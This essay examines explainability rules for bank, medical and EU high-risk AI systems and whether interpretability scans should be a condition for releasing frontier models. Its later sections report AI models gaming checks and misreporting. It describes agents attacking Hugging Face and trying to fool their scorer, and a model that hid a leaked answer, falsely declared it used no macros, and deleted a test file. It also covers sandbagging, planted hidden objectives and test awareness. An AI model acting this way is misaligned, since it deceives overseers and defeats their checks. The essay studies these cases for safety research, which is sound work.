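### What a counterfactual can help a person contest

Counterfactuals are easy to understand, and a company can compute them without examining how the system works internally, so many companies will probably choose them to satisfy the CJEU. Huang and Grote examine how well counterfactuals would help someone contest a decision, and find that this depends on what went wrong.

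Counterfactual explanations work best for contesting discrimination. The statement "if you had been white, we would have offered you an interview" may be enough to justify demanding a review. But a company that wants to be helpful will not normally send it, because good advice concerns things that people can change. Counterfactuals that give someone recourse therefore seldom help them contest the decision. A company that wants to hide discrimination can also choose a harmless counterfactual that may be equally true, such as "if you had had another year of experience".

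Sending every relevant counterfactual would soon become impractical. A model might reject a black woman and go on rejecting her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test the combinations as well as the single attributes. With *n* protected attributes, and only one alternative for each, there are

2ⁿ − 1

combinations to test. Three attributes give 7 and ten give 1,023.

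Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a man, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would not have given him this rating if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a shortage of iron can cause fatigue, so the link between veganism and fatigue is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a reason to object only if he knows these facts and connects them.

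A counterfactual reveals errors in the data mostly by luck. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that hers is already lower, so something must be wrong. If it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, she learns nothing about the mistake. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The GDPR already entitles people to see their personal data, and the CJEU pointed out that this includes the profile CK's phone company had relied on.

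Huang and Grote's main proposal is to let people put their own questions to the model. Behm could have asked whether a better personality test would have got him the job, and then whether a different race would have. This takes the choice of counterfactual away from the company. The number of questions has to be limited, because unlimited questions might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Since most people would not know which questions to ask, Huang and Grote would also provide case workers, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. A case worker who knew about Behm's disorder could have suggested asking about the personality test.

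They leave open how much of this is worth paying for. A case worker's time would cost more than CK's phone contract, and people with money and education would probably make the best use of the questions. Regulators or consumer groups could reduce the cost by asking for many people at once. If a regulator found that birthplace had changed some of a lender's decisions, it could have the lender reopen all of those cases, including those of applicants who never asked for an explanation.

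## What regulators require of organisations that use opaque models

The rights that CK relied on apply only after a decision has gone against someone, but regulators also impose duties earlier, when organisations build, buy or approve a model. Most of these duties concern documentation, testing and human review. Some mention interpretability, but regulators usually let the organisation decide how much a particular use needs.

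### Canadian banks from May 2027

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers every kind of model they use. A bank that wants a black-box loan model will have to do roughly the following:

1. The model's owner states its purpose, decides how much explainability that purpose needs, and considers whether a black box calls for "alternative controls".
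2. The bank rates the model's risk before counting any safeguards, using factors such as the size of the loan portfolio, the model's complexity and its effect on customers.
3. Someone independent of the developers reviews the design, data and performance, and judges whether the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use.
4. An approver decides whether the bank may use the model.
5. The bank monitors the model and reviews it again if its performance, its data or the model itself changes.

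The approver can still accept a model whose logic nobody can show at step 3 if other measures compensate for the weakness or the people responsible justify using the model anyway. Institutions asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, according to the letter published with OSFI's *Guideline E-23*. The final text mentions explainability at several stages but sets no minimum, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach.

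OSFI suggests compensating measures such as narrower use, closer monitoring and capital set aside to cover losses. Capital would help a bank survive a run of bad loans, but it wouldn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. OSFI tells banks to consider biased outcomes, but it defines model risk mainly as risk to the institution, and a bank loses little by refusing one person who would have repaid.

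### American banks and guidance without penalties

In April 2026 three American agencies replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lists three things to check about a model: whether the design is sound, whether the outputs match what later happened, and whether the model keeps working as conditions change.

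For the first part, a bank would traditionally examine the theory behind the model. The agencies accept that this may be impractical for some models, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. A bank could therefore compare its black box with a logistic regression without explaining either. The comparison is reassuring when the two models agree, but it can't show which is right when they disagree, and the bank chose the black box for those cases.

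Banks usually validate a model before its first use, but the agencies allow earlier use for an urgent business need, with closer monitoring or limits on use in the meantime. They also state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. Examiners can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. One such law requires banks to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, and it applies regardless of what the guidance leaves out.

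The guidance excludes generative AI (including language models) and agents that act on their own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). If a bank replaced a conventional loan model with a language model, its system would be more opaque and the guidance would no longer cover it.

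The OCC partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors that a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI. Others are the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, and how far the system acts alone. This framework creates no enforceable standards either.

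State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published its own questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Medical devices cleared on results

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year, without a specialist interpreting the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). Among the 819 patients whose results they could analyse, the program detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared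 about 90% of the rest. The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

US regulators can allow a device onto the market on the basis of trial results, without an explanation of how it reaches each answer. The law requires reasonable assurance that a new device is safe and effective, much as it does for medicines. IDx-DR was not wholly opaque, since its makers built it from separate detectors for signs that eye doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages. But nobody had to trace how the trained parts worked. Its trial took place in ordinary clinics like those that would use the program, so it gave better evidence than a test on old records would.

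Many AI devices have weaker evidence behind them. Most reach the market by a different route, in which the maker shows, often using stored images or records, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Such a test could miss an error like the one about asthma.

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends what documentation makers should include in an application and how they should manage a device from design through to maintenance. In 2024 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which defines transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic.

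Interpretability matters more in deciding which software the FDA regulates. Under a 2016 law, some software that makes recommendations to doctors does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A readable program may thus avoid the FDA review that an opaque one must go through. This seems sensible as long as doctors do review the basis and have the time and knowledge to notice a mistake.

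Generative AI may need different rules, since a device that answers open-ended questions can't be tested on every question. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on how to assess such devices' risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach as "competency-based", which suggests the FDA would focus on what a device can do. The proposal sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports that structure but wants it refined. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities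 for fiscal year 2027.

### Interpreting and overseeing high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding interpretability requirement. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit, to design them to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The maker must also give deployers, the organisations that use the system, instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain an output.

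Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, resist the habit of accepting it without question, and override or stop the system.

Article 13's requirement depends on what "interpret" means. The back-office employee who knows that a score of 0.794 indicates a fairly high risk can interpret it in one sense, without knowing why this applicant received it. If that is enough, a good manual would satisfy Article 13 for a completely opaque model. Article 14 supports a more demanding reading, because it is hard to know when to override a score without knowing what it is based on. But even a system that gives reasons might not make oversight effective, because explanations did little to improve people's decisions in the studies Haag combined.

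Neither article applies yet. The July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, hiring and the other uses listed in the Act. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because they are products covered by existing EU safety law, such as many medical devices, or safety components of those products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which are meant to set out in detail how companies can comply.

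The new dates also create an incentive to bring systems to market early. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender could adopt an opaque model in November 2027 and then have a reason to leave it largely unchanged, even if a later version would be easier to interpret.

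### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

A company choosing an explanation method for compliance can consult *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), which scores ten methods that work on any kind of model.

The researchers first scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Robustness covers whether an explanation stays the same under small changes and resists manipulation, and complexity covers whether it is short or detailed. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the initial scores, then changed every one after reviewing the literature.

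They then decided which properties each part of the Act requires, and gave each a weight *λ* of 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if only partly required. A method's score for one group is

(sum of *λ* × mark/5) ÷ (sum of *λ*)

and its overall score is the average across the groups. Methods of the wrong type drop out. LIME, for example, explains single decisions, so it cannot provide the description of a whole model that Article 11 requires before a system goes on sale.

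Article 86, for example, gives individuals a right to an explanation. For this right, stability is mandatory and resistance to manipulation is partly required. *Anchors*, a method that looks for a short if-then rule that almost guarantees the model's output, received 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness score is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. The table also includes RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP's numbers to build readable rules that imitate the model.

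| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings.

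That check does not test the marks themselves, and SHAP's are generous. Its full marks for faithfulness depend on a program computing the values exactly, which is usually impractical. They are also hard to reconcile with SHAP's poor results in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. If SHAP's two marks for faithfulness under Article 86 fell from 5 to 3, its overall score would drop to 0.67, just below that of Anchors.

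Sovrano and colleagues warn against treating a high score as proof of compliance. The marks compare these ten methods only with one another, and a careless implementation can make a good method perform badly. The Act sets no minimum score, and because the marks are divided by five, even a method with none of the required properties would score 0.2. Articles 13 and 14 also impose duties that no explanation method can meet. For example, a lender could compute perfect SHAP values for every applicant and still give its staff no authority to overrule the model.

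### When the supplier has the evidence

CK's phone company refused her because of a score that another company had calculated. Today, more companies are often involved. A lender may rent software from one firm that runs on a language model from another, with settings chosen by a third. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

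Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but they may not log the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the threshold that turned its output into a refusal. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the decision was made.

Losing access to old versions of a model undermines one of the better remedies for opacity, which is to rerun the model with one fact changed. If an applicant complains in October about a refusal in May, and the May version no longer exists, the lender can only test a different system. OSFI expects banks to keep retired models and their documentation for a set period, but a bank cannot keep a model that it only accessed over the internet.

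The American agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data or method, but they still expect the bank to understand the product's design and to compare its results with actual outcomes. That comparison can show how often a credit score is right, but not why one person's score was low. Article 13 will help more, because it obliges the maker to supply information before use. However, instructions written for every customer do not record which settings produced a particular refusal, so lenders will need contracts that give them those records and access to old versions of the product.

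### Grading the requirement

All three sectors adjust their demands to the risk. The case for doing so, and for including whether people can detect and undo mistakes, is roughly this:

1. Explanations cost money and sometimes accuracy, so regulators should require them where they prevent the most harm.
2. A mistake does less lasting harm if someone notices it and can reverse it.
3. So the requirement should be stricter when the stakes are higher and mistakes are harder to detect or undo.

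Suppose a fraud filter wrongly blocks 2% of card payments, and customers get 95% of those blocks lifted within minutes, so lasting mistakes affect 0.1% of payments. Suppose also that a loan model wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, and only 5% of those get the refusal reversed, so lasting mistakes affect 0.95% of applicants. The loan model makes mistakes half as often, but its lasting mistakes are more than nine times as common. It makes sense to demand more explanation from the lender, even if the fraud filter is more complicated. The OCC (2026) similarly notes that a simple program allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

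The OCC's factors include reversibility, but neither the factors that Morrison Foerster lists nor the FDA's two include detectability. Detectability should be a separate factor. The pneumonia model's mistake about asthma would have been deadly, and ordinary tests would have counted it as a success.

Critics can object that a graded requirement may end up requiring nothing. The bank usually rates its own model, decides how much explanation is enough and, in Canada, can justify using the model without that explanation. In the United States it faces no criticism for ignoring the guidance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers have to sort out many of the risks of AI themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress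 to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

The objection is fair, but it applies more to who grades the risk and how few obligations follow from the grade than to grading itself. A supervisor could set the risk level for lending and specify what lenders must be able to show, while letting them choose their own models. For instance, it could require every lender to keep each version of the model it uses, rerun a sample of refusals with only the applicant's birthplace changed, and report how many decisions changed. A lender whose supplier would not keep old versions available would then have to find another supplier or stop using the model for loans.

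## Interpretability as a condition for releasing frontier models

A bank supervisor who tests a loan model for bias by birthplace knows which fault to look for. The makers of a frontier model also have to worry about faults that nobody has described, in a system that people will connect to their code, their accounts and other computers. Some people therefore think a developer should have to look inside such a model before releasing it. The argument is:

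1. A highly capable model might pursue aims that its makers did not intend.
2. Tests of its behaviour cannot rule this out.
3. Examining its internals could.
4. So its makers should not release it until they have examined its internals and found no such aims.

Premise 1 used to be mostly theoretical. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of a model deceiving people or seeking power in a truly real-world setting. The worry has been harder to call theoretical since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to fool the program that scored them.

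Models that recognise tests are one reason to accept premise 2, and rare behaviour is another. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the model will do the harmful thing about ten times in its first million tasks after release.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could deliberately act this rarely. Researchers told it to use a certain variable name in 1% of programming tasks, which should have produced about 40 uses in 4,000 attempts. With no source of randomness, it never used the name. It used the name twice when the prompt contained a random code it could draw on, and 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to generate randomness. Current models therefore seem bad at deliberately doing something rarely, but a fault can be rare without the model planning it.

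### Amodei's brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei admits how little developers understand their models and makes the best-known case for premise 3. He compares testing a model's behaviour for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but it would be unwise to rely on it.

He wanted a "brain scan", a check-up highly likely to find many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan the model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor orders an MRI before and after treatment. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. The company's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

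That goal is more modest than premise 3. A scan that finds most problems is valuable, but it cannot rule out the one problem that would make a model dangerous.

Amodei called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work, and feared that such systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability methods were ready. But he opposed a legal mandate for interpretability at that stage, because the practice was so undeveloped that nobody could say what a law should require. He preferred a law that made companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

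### From scans to outside inspectors

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if it judged the risk unacceptable, in a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

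The proposal does not mention interpretability. An inspector could use interpretability to test for loss of control, but could also rely entirely on the model's behaviour. Amodei gives a general reason for leaving methods open. He warns that a company working from a fixed list of requirements may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little.

His later essays put more weight on who does the checking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to that of employees, so that they can examine the training process as well as the finished model. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

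*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Earlier in the essay, Amodei includes how well people can look inside a model among several things that determine whether they lose control of it.

The 2027 deadline is near, and the auditors do not sound close to meeting it. On 1 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". According to Axios, he added that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. His remark supports premise 2. On premise 3 he expresses a hope, since auditors who already had a reliable scan would not need new techniques.

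### Looking for planted aims

Researchers can test premise 3 by planting an aim in a model and asking people who haven't been told the aim to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies.

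The three teams with full access found the hidden objective, and the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Amodei cites the exercise as practical experience in using interpretability to find a flaw.

This result is better evidence for giving auditors access than for examining a model's internals. The three winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Searching the training documents can reveal what someone taught a model without examining its activations. A rule based on this result would give auditors the training data as well as the weights.

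A later game was about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Prompts and replies alone were again not enough to identify the sandbagging models, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditors' tools. Several techniques that use a model's internals looked promising. But the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) does not count the results as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge.

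The game also produced no detection rate, because it had ten models and one team, and a team that has learned the answers can't play again. Even a perfect score would have proved little. If all ten models had been sandbagging, a method that misses a quarter of such models would still have caught every one about 6% of the time.

### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has used these tools on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with no planted aim. The system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an unusually broad search of the model's internals.

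Researchers first looked for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it, using a verbalizer to describe in words the model's activations just before each reply. In automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary programming work inside Anthropic, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed such awareness. Anthropic also built a probe for awareness of being tested, which it calls "somewhat noisy", and the probe's results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. A regulator who wanted to limit hidden awareness would have to decide which instrument to rely on.

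To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed three activation patterns linked to being tested, being monitored and acting differently when unobserved, and suppressed unrelated patterns as a control. With the three patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. The effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited, and the overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody knows whether the intervention removed 1% of the awareness or all of it, so it is still unknown how the model would behave with none.

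In one case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer to its task appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without mentioning the leak, and widened the margin of error to make the figure look less suspicious. Features associated with cheating and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. None of these features had been active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident, something a log of its actions could not have shown.

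But anyone reading the model's chain of thought could have caught the deceit without any of these tools, because the model wrote there that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

The tools added more in another example, where nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used them anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The verbalizer's output described a trick to mislead a grader. In a similar case, where the model deleted a test file, the verbalizer again detected thoughts about grading, but a sparse autoencoder detected none. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small. That may be right, but verbalizer output is known to include fabricated claims, and the researchers did not test whether the hidden thoughts influenced what the model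 did.

People have also misread the results on "unsafe" features. In the system card's main example, the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching, and the model continued its task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, strengthening such a feature a little made the bad action more common, and strengthening it a lot made it rarer. Astral Codex Ten instead reports that the model became more aggressive when Anthropic blocked these features, because it could no longer think that an action was too risky.

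This still poses a difficulty for premise 3, because a scan that finds the "unsafe" feature active does not by itself show whether the feature makes the model more or less likely to perform the act.

Anthropic's researchers also had trouble tracing changes in misbehaviour during training to particular internal causes. In some cases they did better by searching the training data for key phrases, which fits the result of the 2025 game. They did most of this work on earlier versions of the model, so their findings describe systems closely related to the finished one.

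Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of what the model could do, rather than because its behaviour could not be explained. According to *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, the model could have revealed previously unknown security flaws in nearly all the world's major software to attackers. Testers can see such an ability in a model's behaviour.

### One layer among several

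Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He argues that people who distrust behavioural tests are right about the tests' flaws but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools also have errors, and networks store concepts in overlapping ways that make them hard to separate. He doubts that either approach, or both together, will make safeguards against superintelligent systems highly reliable, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

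His hardest question is how to prove that a model contains no deceptive machinery. It is unclear whether researchers would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. In the discussion under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any hidden deception. Another replied that existing explanations account for more like 20 to 50% of the tiny parts they cover. Someone might also build a deceptive model from parts that each look innocent.

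Nanda still wants developers to look inside their models, as one layer of defence among several. The value of a second layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose tests of behaviour miss 20 out of 100 deceptive models and a scan of their internals misses 30. If the failures are unrelated, only 6 models get past both. If the scan misses all the models that the tests miss, 20 do. Scanning could help because a model that has learned to behave well in front of testers has not necessarily learned to hide signs of deception in its internals. Nanda's other layers include reading the chain of thought, editing it so that the model "concludes" it is not being tested, and questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies.

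Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) holds that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. Introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. In the interview, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes, which are simple and boring but work. His team has since given up on complete reverse-engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's new policy of choosing work that it can check on today's models against a concrete safety goal.

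He was pessimistic about human research, but he did not feel able to predict what huge numbers of AIs working on interpretability might achieve. That exception matters more now than it did in May 2025. AI does a growing part of the work of building its successors, so his forecast about human research may not hold for long.

His objection defeats premise 3 for now if "could" means that a scan could rule out unintended aims. It doesn't defeat the weaker premise that a scan can find some problems that tests of behaviour miss, as it may have done with the macros. That premise supports a duty to look inside a model before releasing it, but not a ban that lasts until a scan finds no problems, because nobody yet knows how far to trust such a result.

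### What developers must do now

Current rules do not impose even that duty. The leading companies' own frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do. If tests show a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company has to add protections.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Amodei, whose company supported both, describes them as transparency laws. A developer can comply with either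 law by reporting only behavioural tests.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a condition for release. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories agree to evaluate a model before putting it on the market, and to release it only if they judge the risks acceptable. They may use many kinds of evidence, including adversarial testing and experiments on models with planted faults. The code mentions transparent chains of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure, but it doesn't require developers to explain a model's internals.

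In the United States, neither state law makes a developer wait for anyone's permission to release a model. Axios wrote in September that the companies were racing ahead with "no required oversight", which is fair about approval but too strong about disclosure. A federal law could increase or reduce the oversight required. Anthropic drafted one such bill, a variation on a federal proposal called the Frontier Act, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) thinks the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

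### The price of waiting

Pachocki wants governments to turn the companies' commitments into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

His bars would apply earlier than a condition for release. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that took effect only at release would not have stopped them. If a model might have aims of its own, the danger begins when someone first gives it tools and a network connection, even if no customer can use it yet.

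The same essay gives the best argument against long delays. Pachocki expects attackers to have very capable AI, and thinks defenders will need powerful, well-aligned systems to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. He thinks there is little time to fix critical software with the best available models, but adds that this urgency must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Amodei agrees about defence, and also opposes a complete stop because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because people would lose its benefits. He accepts shorter delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. In the same passage, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies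 are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a company that waited alone for a reliable brain scan of its model could lose its whole lead before the scan arrived. If a country applied the condition to all its companies, waiting would not put any of them behind the others, but foreign competitors could still gain on them.

A developer can release a model only to vetted defenders. This protects well against misuse, because criminals don't get the model, but less well against a model with aims its developer didn't intend, because the defenders will use it on banks, power grids and operating systems. They therefore have more reason than most customers to want the model audited first.

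### What a workable requirement would specify

In 2025 Amodei objected that nobody could say what a law requiring scans of AI models should specify. That objection still holds for a general "brain scan", but a regulator could write a narrower rule.

The condition would have to name a specific defect, such as "conceals from the user that it broke an instruction", which is what Mythos Preview did with the leaked answer. Two auditors could agree on whether a model had done this, whereas "misalignment" is too vague to test.

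The rule would also need a minimum detection rate and a limit on false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate models have the defect, and a scan catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Of the 865 models with a clean result, 10 are defective, or about 1.2%. If the scan catches only half of the defective models, that figure rises to 5.5%, which is more than half the original risk of 10%. With the better scan, a third of the flagged models are still sound, so a flag should lead to further investigation before anyone blocks a release.

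Someone then has to show that the scan achieves these rates, and the obvious way is to run blind games with planted defects. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches at least 90% of the defects, auditors would have to find 29 out of 29. By the rule of three, they would have to find about 300 without a miss to show 99%, and about 3,000 to show the 99.9% that Nanda has in mind. Teams of experts who can each play only once can't run that many games. Automated auditors could play as often as necessary, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found them still severely limited at the end of 2025.

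The planted defects should also vary in kind and in how the model acquired them, as they do in *AuditBench*, because a method may succeed by recognising one team's way of planting them. However many games are run, an aim that arises in ordinary training may still look different from any that people plant, so the rule could certify a scan only for defects like those in the games.

Before the company gives the model wide access to company systems, auditors would need the training data and the exact version the company plans to use.

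Finally, the rule would have to specify what a developer may do after a bad result. Training the model until the scan finds nothing wrong can backfire, as it can with written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten explains that a model penalised for an activation pattern that helps it earn rewards may start storing the same concept in another pattern, which the probe does not detect. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its monitoring of Mythos Preview had exposed, but never used the features directly as a training signal. A regulator could write that restriction into the rule and have an outside auditor keep a second set of probes that the developer never sees.
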